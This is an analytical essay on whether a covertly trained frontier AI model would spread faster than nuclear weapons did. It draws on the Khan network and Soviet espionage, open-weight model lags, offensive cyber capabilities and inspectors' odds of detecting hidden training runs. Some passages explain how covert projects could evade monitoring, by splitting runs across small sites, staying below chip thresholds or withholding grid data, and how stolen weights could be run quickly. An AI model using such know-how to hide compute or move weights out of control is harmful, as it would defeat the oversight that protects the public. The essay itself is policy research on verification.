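Most of the ways a secret model could escape require no government decision. Musharraf's defence of Khan points to the main danger, which is a lack of supervision. Pakistan hid its programme by letting a few people work unsupervised, and one of them used that freedom to sell its technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network* quotes Clary calling the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever". A covert AI project would also have to choose between secrecy and supervision. The more auditors and ministers it admits, the more likely the secret is to get out, but if it excludes them, it has nobody to notice an extra copy of the model.

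An insider might want money, or might share Griffin's belief that the world is safer when everyone has the weapon. That belief would be a stronger motive in AI, because one person could act on it alone. Khan needed workshops, shippers and a friendly free port, while a researcher with access to the weights would need a way to get the files out, and could publish them without finding a buyer. Conscience could instead lead an insider who objected to the project to report it to inspectors without copying anything.

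Rival agencies would increase the number of copies. If the army, the intelligence service and a state laboratory each wanted its own copy, each would have its own staff and foreign partners. Khan's rivalry with the Atomic Energy Commission gave him a reason, unrelated to Pakistan's foreign policy, to seek North Korean missiles. An AI laboratory might likewise trade part of its model for chips or data to get ahead of a domestic competitor.

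A violator would also be a convenient target for theft. A company that suspects a break-in can call the police, hire outside investigators and warn other developers. The Netherlands could try Khan in open court. A government hiding a forbidden model could do none of this without explaining what it had lost, nor could it ask another country to arrest the thief. The handicap would be small for a great power with a capable counter-intelligence service, and larger for a small state or a company working in secret. If the thief were a government bound by the same agreement, it would keep quiet too, and two parties would have the model without anyone else knowing.

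### Why companies publish weights

Companies now give away models that were expensive to train, mostly for commercial reasons. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that publishing models did not reduce his company's revenue, because its business was not selling access to them, and kept it from depending on a competitor's system. Developers that trail the leaders can use free weights to attract users and outside programmers, who may later pay for hosting or support. Chinese developers can also reach foreign customers who would not send data to a server in China but can run the model locally. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said that publication also earns his company respect and helps it attract talented staff.

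Almost none of this applies to a secret state project. It has no customers to win, and it cannot recruit with a model it denies having. Even companies become less willing to publish as the stakes rise. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as it approached superintelligence. Companies' habit of open release is therefore poor evidence about what a covert holder would do. The exception is the wish to undercut a leader. A trailing government might leak its model anonymously for that reason if it expected to lose the race anyway.

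### Which holders would behave like Pakistan?

The holder most likely to pass on a secret success is a middle-ranking state that depends on foreign chips, is short of money and has no powerful protector to offend. The risk would be greater if the state left the work to a nearly independent laboratory whose suppliers also had other customers. A private company that trained a forbidden model for a government would closely resemble such a laboratory, since its managers would have their own debts, partners and ambitions.

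A leading power with its own chips and firm control over its researchers would have much less reason to share. The nearest precedent is the United States, which cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain in 1946, although British scientists had helped to build the first bomb. A state under a superpower's protection might also hold back, as Argentina did, if the superpower knew about the state's success. But Soviet spies had already taken the main American secrets by 1946, so refusing to share would not be enough to keep a leading power's model from spreading.

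## Would one covert AI success spread faster than a first bomb did?

Before a capability reaches its next holder, somebody has to sell it, give it away or steal it. The goods or files then have to move, and the recipient has to make them work (absorption). Another wait follows before the new holder passes the capability on. An AI model can be copied in hours, but that saves little time if it takes ten years for anyone to get access to the files.

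Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these four delays for nuclear weapons and AI. The nuclear figures come from separate histories, and the figures for a covert AI success are mostly inferred.

### How long each delay was for nuclear weapons

| Delay | Pakistan to Khan's buyers | United States to the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone transfers or takes the capability | About 9 years, from first enrichment (1978) to the Iranian deal (1987) | None, because spies were at work before the first test in July 1945 |
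| Transfer | 9 years of known deliveries to Iran, about 13 to Libya | Several years of reports, alongside Soviet research |
| Absorption | 19 years to announced enrichment in Iran, about 13 to a plant in North Korea, never in Libya | 4 years from the American test to the Soviet one |
| Next onward transfer | None confirmed for centrifuges | 9 years, from the first Soviet test to Soviet help for China |

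The Iranian deal came nine years after Khan's plant first enriched uranium. If we count instead from the mid-1980s, when Pakistan had enough material for a weapon, it took only two or three years. Khan made his first offer to Libya earlier, in January 1984, less than six years after the plant first enriched uranium. The Iranian deal came 11 years before Pakistan tested a bomb, so a state can pass on the means of making a weapon before it has tested one.

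The network found three known buyers in the 16 years to 2003, about one every five years, and most of the delay came after the sale. Iran made its deal nine years after Pakistan first enriched uranium, and announced its own enrichment 19 years after that. None of the three buyers has used Khan's technology to build a first bomb. Even if Iran had received and mastered everything immediately, it would still have been nine years behind Pakistan.

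The spread of the bomb after the first American test in 1945 provides a second baseline. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. That is four new nuclear powers in 19 years, again about one every five years. But these countries had working bombs, whereas Khan's buyers had mostly drawings and parts.

These dates do not show how fast the American bomb spread, because the four countries built their bombs in different ways. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, British scientists had worked on the project, and China had Soviet help. France relied mainly on its own scientists.

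### What espionage saved the Soviet Union

The Soviet case is the closest precedent for a stolen AI model, because the recipient was a great power with excellent scientists. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, physicists on the Manhattan Project, separately gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it. *Spies* (Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, 2009) estimates that Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material in total.

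David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, which would mean that espionage saved two or three years out of six or seven. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but it is more believable than Gordin's view because checking a design is usually easier than inventing one.

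The thief of an AI model would have much less checking to do than Soviet scientists had with the stolen bomb design. The scientists could not be certain that the design worked until they had built a reactor, produced plutonium and exploded a bomb. The thief could run the model on problems with known answers and have a good idea of its ability within days.

Espionage also weakened Western control of uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up much of the world's best ore. The poorer Soviet ore was good enough for making plutonium, but extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a simpler type of bomb would have been slower and more expensive. The stolen design for a plutonium bomb therefore made controlling the ore less effective, and a stolen training method that needs fewer chips would weaken chip controls in the same way.

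### Why the predicted proliferation cascades mostly failed to appear

How soon a country passed on nuclear technology depended more on politics than on the time needed to master it. The Soviet Union began helping China nine years after its own first test, and China began helping Pakistan 17 years after its own. France was already helping Israel build a reactor when it tested its first bomb in 1960.

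Many people expected the bomb to spread faster than it did. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980 at most eight countries had built a nuclear explosive. Kennedy was worried less about sales like Khan's than about each new nuclear power frightening its neighbours into building their own bombs.

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *Nuclear Dominoes* (2014) that China's 1964 test did push other countries towards the bomb, although some scholars conclude that these chain reactions are a myth. He also argues that fear of a cascade led the United States to work much harder to stop those countries. The prediction of a cascade was therefore partly self-defeating. India still tested a device in 1974, but Taiwan gave up its programme under American pressure.

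Miller's explanation fits the long delays in the table. A government that decided to build a bomb needed years to produce the material, and the United States could use those years to threaten, bargain or offer protection. If putting an AI model into use takes only days or weeks, the small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence that the model would stay with a few holders.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

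The best available measurements for AI compare closed models with open-weight ones. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a closed model on public sale first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier gaps were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind.

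By 3 December the figure for K3.1 Pro had risen to 93 days, although neither K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it matched had changed. The figure rose because Raschka measures the age of the best open-weight score, which increases by a day every day until a better open model appears. The gap at release is therefore a better measure of how long rivals take to catch up.

Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from January to late May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with earlier closed ones on an index built from many tests. The lag averaged four months, up from three between 2023 and October 2025. This method counts an open model as caught up even if it is probably slightly worse, as long as the difference could be due to chance. If the open model's estimated score has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates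 a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete.

The lag in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, included tests on 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind the closed models on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated attacks. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a US government testing centre, put the same model about six months behind in general ability and four in hacking.

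These lags probably understate how far open-weight models are behind the frontier. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. Safeguards can also lower some closed models' scores. Mozilla points out that one widely used index scores Claude Fable 5 as customers get it, with some requests handed to another model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without that handoff.

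Most open-weight developers train their own models instead of copying someone else's weights. The lags of two to seven months therefore reflect their research, training and testing, as well as anything they learned from the leader, and don't measure how long a transfer takes. A stolen copy would have the original's full ability on the first day.

### Hacking ability as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because Anthropic deliberately restricted access to it. According to *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026), Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post for Anthropic, describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated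 exploits (working attacks on software flaws) on its own from start to finish.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 211 days after that announcement. There appears to be no published test of both models under the same conditions, so these dates don't show that the ability took seven months to become public. Moonshot had also weakened its model's hacking ability before release by removing cyberattack material from the training data. This cut the score on one hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

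These scores came from Moonshot's launch announcement. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were public. K3.1 Pro's position on Raschka's general index doesn't establish how good it is at hacking either, because a model can match another overall and be worse at hacking.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a closer match. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model in mid-August, the company said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after evaluating the model with selected security partners. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, the weights were public less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

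Fasano and colleagues conclude that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if people see open models as dangerous, but independent evidence supports the basic claim. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 worked from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

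GLM-5.3 can therefore build exploits on its own, but this does not make it as good as Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's best-known result, 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, beat Fable 5, but that test measures how well a model finds known flaws. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a June essay by Epoch AI, Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits, while its gain in discovering flaws was unclear.

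Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced. GLM-5.3 probably had the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview within five months of that announcement, but at a lower level.

It is harder to predict when open models will reach Mythos Preview's full level. Epoch AI estimated in a June essay that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. If closed models in general reached its level in November 2026 and open ones followed four to seven months later, an open model would match it between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's results suggest that it may happen sooner. Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI warned that the lag it had measured did not predict whether open models would match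 the jump.

The case is also weak evidence about how a truly secret model would spread. Anthropic announced in April that this ability was possible, and 63 days later, on 9 June, it began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Rivals never went through a long period when they couldn't use such a model and didn't know it existed.

### Would a hidden model spread more slowly?

Rivals can train on a public model's answers, sometimes within a day of its release, and see which abilities are worth pursuing. According to the newsletter Interconnects, DeepSeek produced R1 by switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. It could do so partly because OpenAI was already selling a reasoning model.

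A government hiding a forbidden model would give rivals neither its answers nor a published score to aim at. The measured lags also start when a closed model goes on sale, not when its developer first has it working. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that companies may have stronger models that they have not released. Even the lags for commercial models would be longer if counted from the first success, and a secret project might never have a public release to measure from. Rivals working on their own would therefore probably take longer than two to seven months to match a covert success.

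A leak could reverse this. The Meta model that leaked in 2023 was online about a week after Meta announced it. Khan's network had to supply each buyer separately, but someone who put a model's weights online would make them available at the same time to every government, company and criminal group that wanted them. These recipients would then differ only in their chips and staff, and those who could not yet use the model could keep a copy until they could.

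A thief working for a government would be more likely to keep the model secret, so the number of holders would grow step by step. RAND's security levels include operations by the leading intelligence services that last from about a year to several years. These durations give a rough idea of the time involved, but they are not forecasts of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that every holder loses a copy of its model to one new holder after a year, and that the new holder needs a month to put it to use. The number of holders would double every 13 months, growing from one to eight in a little over three years. If each theft took nine years, the same growth would take about 27 years, even if copying the files still took only hours. The speed of the spread would depend almost entirely on how well each holder guarded its copy and whether it wanted to share.

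### Spread or independent arrival?

If a second country has a powerful model six months after the first, it may have copied the first model, learned from it or succeeded by itself. Telling these apart requires estimating when the second country would have succeeded without the first model. Holloway could attempt this for the Soviet bomb because historians had American and Soviet records. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for a frontier AI model.

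Independent work probably explains much of how other developers have caught up. Interconnects attributes Kimi K3 to scaling up known methods with better data, algorithms and tools, though American officials say distillation helped. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. That training doesn't require access to Mythos Preview. Developers with similar methods and enough chips may reach the same result a few months apart, much as several countries could develop centrifuges without buying from Khan.

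Falling costs also add to the number of capable developers without any theft, a process Kembery calls "diffusion". Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

Under an agreement that halted frontier research, copying would account for a larger share of the spread than it does among today's companies, even if the total spread was smaller. Countries that obeyed the agreement would stop working towards the forbidden model, so most independent successes would come from other violators, whose projects would be hidden and probably smaller. A covert success might then remain unmatched for years unless someone copied it.

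News of the success could start a third process, like the chain reactions Miller describes. Governments that learned of the violation might leave the agreement and resume their own work. India exploded its first device ten years after China's first test. AI developers that still had their chips and research teams might need only months, since the measured lags show how quickly active competitors can follow a success they can see. After a long halt, they would probably be slower, because researchers would have moved to other work and companies might have sold or repurposed their chips.

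### Which delays shrink?

| Delay | Closed model on public sale | Covert success |
|---|---|---|
| Until someone transfers or takes the capability | A day or less for distillation; unknown for theft | Unknown: days after a careless leak, perhaps years for a theft, possibly never |
| Transfer | Days or weeks to collect useful answers | Hours for the weights, or about three months through a tightly limited connection |
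| Absorption | Weeks or months to train another model | Probably days or weeks to run a copy; much longer to train a successor |
| Next onward transfer | Immediate if the new developer publishes its weights | Unknown if the recipient keeps the model secret; immediate if it publishes |

The transfer itself shrinks most, from roughly a decade of deliveries to an afternoon for a thief with good access.

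Absorption shrinks nearly as much for a recipient that only wants to run the model, because that doesn't take much hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which would fit on a single server of eight H100 chips at one byte per weight. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a model in the three-trillion-weight class, which would need about five such servers. A recipient that wanted to use a copy on a national scale or train something better would still face the shortages of chips and skilled people described earlier, so absorption could take years in that case.

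The wait for a first transfer may be no shorter for an AI model than for a bomb. It depends on loyalty, security and politics, which don't change just because the product is a file. A leading power that kept its model offline and gave access to very few people could keep it to itself for longer than Pakistan did its centrifuges. The wait for the next transfer may be no shorter either, because a government that had secretly obtained the model would have its own reasons to hide it.

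For two well-matched great powers, the Soviet precedent suggests a much shorter wait. Soviet intelligence already had sources inside the Manhattan Project before Hiroshima. A government with an informant in a rival's AI project could likewise take the weights as soon as training finished, without the four years the Soviet Union spent turning a stolen design into a bomb.

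## Does faster spread make the first success more important to detect?

If inspectors uncovered a forbidden AI project a year after it finished its model, several governments might already be running copies. Arms control has two well-known standards for how soon inspectors should find a violation, but neither accounts for the possibility that the violator could pass the weapon to others.

### How soon is soon enough?

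The first standard comes from the agreements that let the IAEA inspect nuclear plants in states without the bomb. Their stated objectives are to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in a "timely" way, and to deter it through the risk of early detection. The agreements don't define these terms (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). An advisory group proposed numbers in 1977, and the agency accepted them as guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

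The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency's time goals for detection depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal bomb components. It assumes the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the weapon.

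| Diverted material | Estimated time to make components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in fresh compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates come from the agency's 2022 glossary, and the goals from an earlier edition that Cochran quotes. Cochran finds the estimate for metal realistic but is puzzled that the detection goal is at least three times as long. Shortening the goal to match the estimate would not help much, because inspectors have to report to the agency's board, and the board to the Security Council, before diplomacy can begin. Inspectors could meet the agency's goals and still be too late to prevent a bomb.

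The negotiator Paul Nitze defined the American standard for verification in hearings on the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished Soviet and American intermediate-range missiles. He wanted to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes this definition and notes that in 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that inspectors should also be able to spot patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

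According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), no treaty is completely verifiable, and political leaders have to judge which violations matter. That standard is now mainly a precedent, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

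A test that focuses on one rival can miss the rival's allies. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a Soviet type that the INF Treaty banned. Until then the United States had not known that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had any. The Soviet Union said it had transferred the missiles before the treaty took effect, and none of the three recipients was a party to it. Hafemeister counts 72 transferred missiles, compared with 239 that the Soviet Union declared and destroyed. American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany owned.

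Leaving out onward transfer was reasonable for nuclear material, because a state that gives away a significant quantity no longer has it. That reason does not apply to a model's weights, because whoever shares them still has a copy.

### Counting the later holders

A standard could include onward transfer by weighting each missed violation by the number of holders it leads to. No published standard for AI appears to do this, so the values here are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors detect a violation in time, which here means before the first copy leaves. Let *h* be the harm from the first holder, *n* the number of further holders that its success causes, and *c* the harm from each of those. Then:

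*expected loss = (1 − p)(h + nc)*

The first bracket is the chance of missing the violation, and the second is the harm from missing it. Suppose that *h* and *c* both equal 1 and that governments will tolerate an expected loss of 0.2. If the model never spreads, *n* is 0 and *p* has to be at least 0.80, which means inspectors can miss no more than one violation in five. If it reaches three more holders, a missed violation does four times as much harm, so *p* has to be at least 0.95 and inspectors can miss no more than one in 20.

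*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) bases part of its model of secret weapons programmes on IAEA planning standards, which it says aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. With the values above, a 90 per cent chance would be enough with one further holder but not with two.

The result depends heavily on *c*. A criminal group with a copy might do more harm than the government that trained the model, so *c* could be greater than 1. It could also be negative if the main danger is one state gaining a monopoly, because a rival with a copy might restrain that state, much as Kroenig expects a newly armed state to constrain a stronger one. With *c* at −0.1 and three further holders, the required *p* falls to about 0.71. Spread raises the required *p* only if later holders add to the danger, which seems more likely for hacking or biological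 weapons than for the balance between two great powers.

The formula also leaves out deterrence, because it gives the loss per attempted violation. The IAEA considers deterrence essentially impossible to quantify but expects it to grow with the agency's ability to detect violations. A higher *p* should therefore also mean fewer attempts.

### Detection in a race with copying

Whether inspectors can reach a given *p* depends on how much time they have. Suppose that detection and the first transfer each happen at a constant average rate, *μ* for detection and *λ* for transfer, and that both clocks start when the model is ready. On any day, the chance of each event is proportional to its rate, so the chance that detection comes first is:

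*μ / (μ + λ)*

The chance that inspectors detect a secret program before its first transfer is the average wait for a transfer divided by the sum of the average waits for transfer and detection. Pakistan's technology took nine years to reach its first known buyer. If that is the average wait for a transfer, and inspectors need two years on average, their chance of coming first is 9 in 11, or about 82%.

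| Average wait for first transfer | Average wait for detection | Chance that detection comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 2 years | 82% |
| 3 months | 2 years | 11% |
| 3 months | 20 days | 82% |

Three months is one thirty-sixth of nine years, so inspectors also have to work 36 times as fast to keep the same odds.

Both inputs are uncertain. Three months is an assumption, since nobody knows how long a covert model would stay with its first holder. The two-year figure is adapted from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a study of how to find hidden training sites through their electricity use. Parshall aims to discover a covert run within two years, which is a deadline rather than an average. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of meeting that deadline, they would take about eight months on average. With a three-month average transfer time,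 they would then find the run before the model was transferred 27 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent but still poor.

Governments also need time to act on what they learn. In Khan's case, they watched the sales to Libya for more than three years before seizing a shipment. Suppose a response takes only one month after detection. With a nine-year wait for the first transfer, the chance of responding before the transfer is 81 per cent, almost the same as the chance of detecting the first success by then. With a three-month wait and detection in 20 days, the chance of detection before the transfer is 82 per cent, but the chance of responding in time is 59 per cent.

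These figures improve a great deal if inspectors start looking before the model is finished. Suppose a covert project takes two years to prepare and train its model, and inspectors still take an average of two years to find a project. They would then have a 63 per cent chance of finding it before the model exists. The three months or so between completion and the first transfer add only four percentage points. To reach 82 per cent, inspectors would need an average of about 16 months instead of 20 days. To reach the 95 per cent required for three further holders, they would need an average of about nine months instead of less than five days.

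In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) makes the same point without the arithmetic. Daley writes that a monitoring system "provides information, not a warning" if it finds a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### What can inspectors find before a model exists?

A large training run is easier to see than most steps in AI development because it needs many chips, a lot of power and people to coordinate the work. Daley points out that it can produce evidence before the model is complete. Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China declare large runs in advance and let monitors check them. The agreement would need monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and consequences that both sides had agreed on beforehand.

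A violator would not declare its run, so inspectors would first have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Parshall estimates that a run of 10^27 arithmetic operations over two years would need about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, so a single site of that size should be visible. But 20,000 chips are about a thousandth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips the paper counts worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of those to a company but had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total. Governments with spies and legal powers could presumably find more.

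Smaller sites are harder to find, and a project could divide its training among many of them. Parshall argues that even a site with 16 H100s would stand out in electricity data, because it uses as much power as about 20 American homes and runs day and night. BC Hydro, an electricity company in British Columbia, did something similar when it searched its network for cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, similar to a 16-chip site, and reports that the company cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Some AI sites would still need a physical inspection. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this means about 30,000 visits a year in the United States, similar to the number made by the country's workplace safety regulator.

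This kind of search works best against a private violator in a country whose government wants to catch it. A government with its own covert project could refuse to share the electricity data. Foreign inspectors would then depend on satellites, intelligence and whatever access the agreement gave them.

Access to a known data centre would help inspectors even if its operator lied about what the chips were doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether power measurements can reveal AI training. A single five-minute recording can miss a disguised run, but the chance of detection grows as training continues, and with enough time the method catches even the hardest cases in the study. Inspectors therefore have many more chances to detect a long training run than to detect the copying of its result, which takes only a few hours.

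Research is harder to detect than training, since many useful experiments need only a few chips. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms for enforcing limits on it. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against them.

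Some of these measures have precedents. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects through their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI agreement could also promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state cannot refuse a short-notice inspection of any site on its territory, but no member has ever requested one. A similar right to inspect AI projects would help little against one that could finish in two years if governments were just as reluctant to use it.

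The more people a project employs, the sooner one of them is likely to report it. As a rough illustration, suppose a project employs 500 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in any year. Inspectors would wait two years on average for the first report. If AI systems did most of the research and the project needed only 50 people, the average wait would be 20 years. Scher warns that automated research would be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, so an agreement made after such automation would lose much of its best source of information.

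Later holders would be even harder to find. Running one copy of a trillion-weight model takes about 16 H100s, while the training site in Parshall's example has about 20,000. The draft agreement that Parshall and Scher both use would let an owner leave at most about 16 unregistered. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. A recipient that only wanted to run the model could stay below all of these thresholds. The first success is the most important to detect partly because it may be the only one that inspectors have a good chance of detecting.

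### Would rivals have succeeded anyway?

The formula counts only holders that would not have obtained the model without the first success. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University argue in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months because the core methods are well known. If several rivals were about to succeed anyway, *n* would be close to zero and a higher standard of detection would achieve little.

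This objection is strong while developers are competing, as they are today, but much weaker under an agreement that has stopped them. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on frontier research would then fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

A copy still matters if it only gives a rival the model sooner. Suppose three rivals each get the model six months early, and each early copy does a quarter as much harm as one given to a holder that would never have had the model (*c* = 0.25). The required *p* is then 0.89, roughly midway between the earlier results of 0.80 and 0.95.

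### Do more recipients make discovery more likely?

A secret is harder to keep when more people share it. If outsiders had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching each holder within a year, they would have a 59 per cent chance of catching at least one of four. Khan's network gave intelligence agencies several governments and many middlemen to watch. Washington learned about the SS-23 missiles because a recipient announced that it had them.

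Discovery of this kind usually comes after a transfer. That mattered less for missiles and centrifuges, which their owners could destroy or hand over. With a model, inspectors who caught one of four holders would still have to find the other three, and they could not be sure there were only three. Investigators who tried to trace copies of the Tinners' warhead plans faced the same problem.

Late discovery still has some value because it might stop four holders from becoming ten. The prospect of late discovery might also discourage a government from sharing its model with a careless ally, though it would do little to stop a thief. These effects reduce *n*, but they cannot undo the first transfer.

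### Could a higher standard prevent an agreement?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A demand for 95 per cent detection could similarly lead an AI agreement to leave out the activities that are hardest to verify.

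Some people who ask for better verification don't want an agreement at all. The preface to a 1985 book by Krass makes this point about nuclear arms control, and Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to propose "killer amendments" that look like technical requirements. Stricter monitoring could also help spies, because inspectors checking a training run may need to know how many chips a laboratory has, how it connects them and what it runs on them. A government that fears spying will allow less access, which leaves more uncertainty and gives opponents a reason to demand stricter monitoring.

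False alarms are another problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* sets the false alarm rate of its tests at 1 per cent. If inspectors applied such a test once to 10,000 lawful sites, they would wrongly suspect about 100. Follow-up visits could clear most of them, but a government that had to respond within days might act on a mistake before the visits were finished.

The best reply is that countries can start with a weaker verification system and improve it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The IAEA's early inspections focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, but other governments discovered these weapons programmes, or the states abandoned them, before any produced a bomb. Iraq came close, which persuaded governments to strengthen the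 inspections. However, the IAEA could survive its early failures because a state with a secret nuclear site still needed years to make a weapon. An AI agreement that missed a finished model might not get the chance to improve.

An imperfect agreement may still be better than none. With *p* at 0.80 and three further holders, the expected loss from an attempted violation is 0.8, four times the tolerable amount. Without any monitoring, it would be 4. This comparison somewhat overstates the agreement's benefit, because countries that had stopped their own research would be less able to respond to a violator. Even so, it suggests treating 95 per cent as a goal to work towards over time rather than a condition for signing.

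Slowing the first transfer would help as much as speeding up detection, because halving *λ* in the formula for the race has the same effect as doubling *μ*. Scher's non-proliferation measures include better security at AI companies and rules about releasing weights, although Scher doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. These measures could protect lawful models and existing methods, but they would do little to protect the violator's own model, because inspectors cannot improve security at a project they don't know about.

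### Would defences be a better use of the effort?

Some researchers would put most of the effort into preparing for the spread of AI capabilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued that controlling which systems exist and who has them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They called for measures that reduce the harm from a given level of spread.

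Toner's 2025 *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* developed the idea by distinguishing the frontier from a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier keeps getting more expensive, but the cost of repeating any particular achievement falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. She therefore opposes restricting dangerous capabilities indefinitely and wants governments to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. For example, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, or help power companies improve their computer security.

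Kapoor and Narayanan add that non-proliferation depends on a single chokepoint, so if it is a country's main defence, one discovery that makes training much cheaper could cause sudden instability. They cite automated tools for finding software flaws, which have been freely available and better than unaided humans for years. Developers used the same tools to find and fix the flaws, and governments did not need to restrict access. They accept that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

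Better defences would lower the standard inspectors must meet. If they halved both *h* and *c*, the required *p* with three further holders would fall from 0.95 to 0.90. Unlike inspections, they would also work against countries outside the agreement and capabilities that spread through independent research. For misuse that governments can already foresee, such as attacks on hospital computers, defences may well be the better investment.

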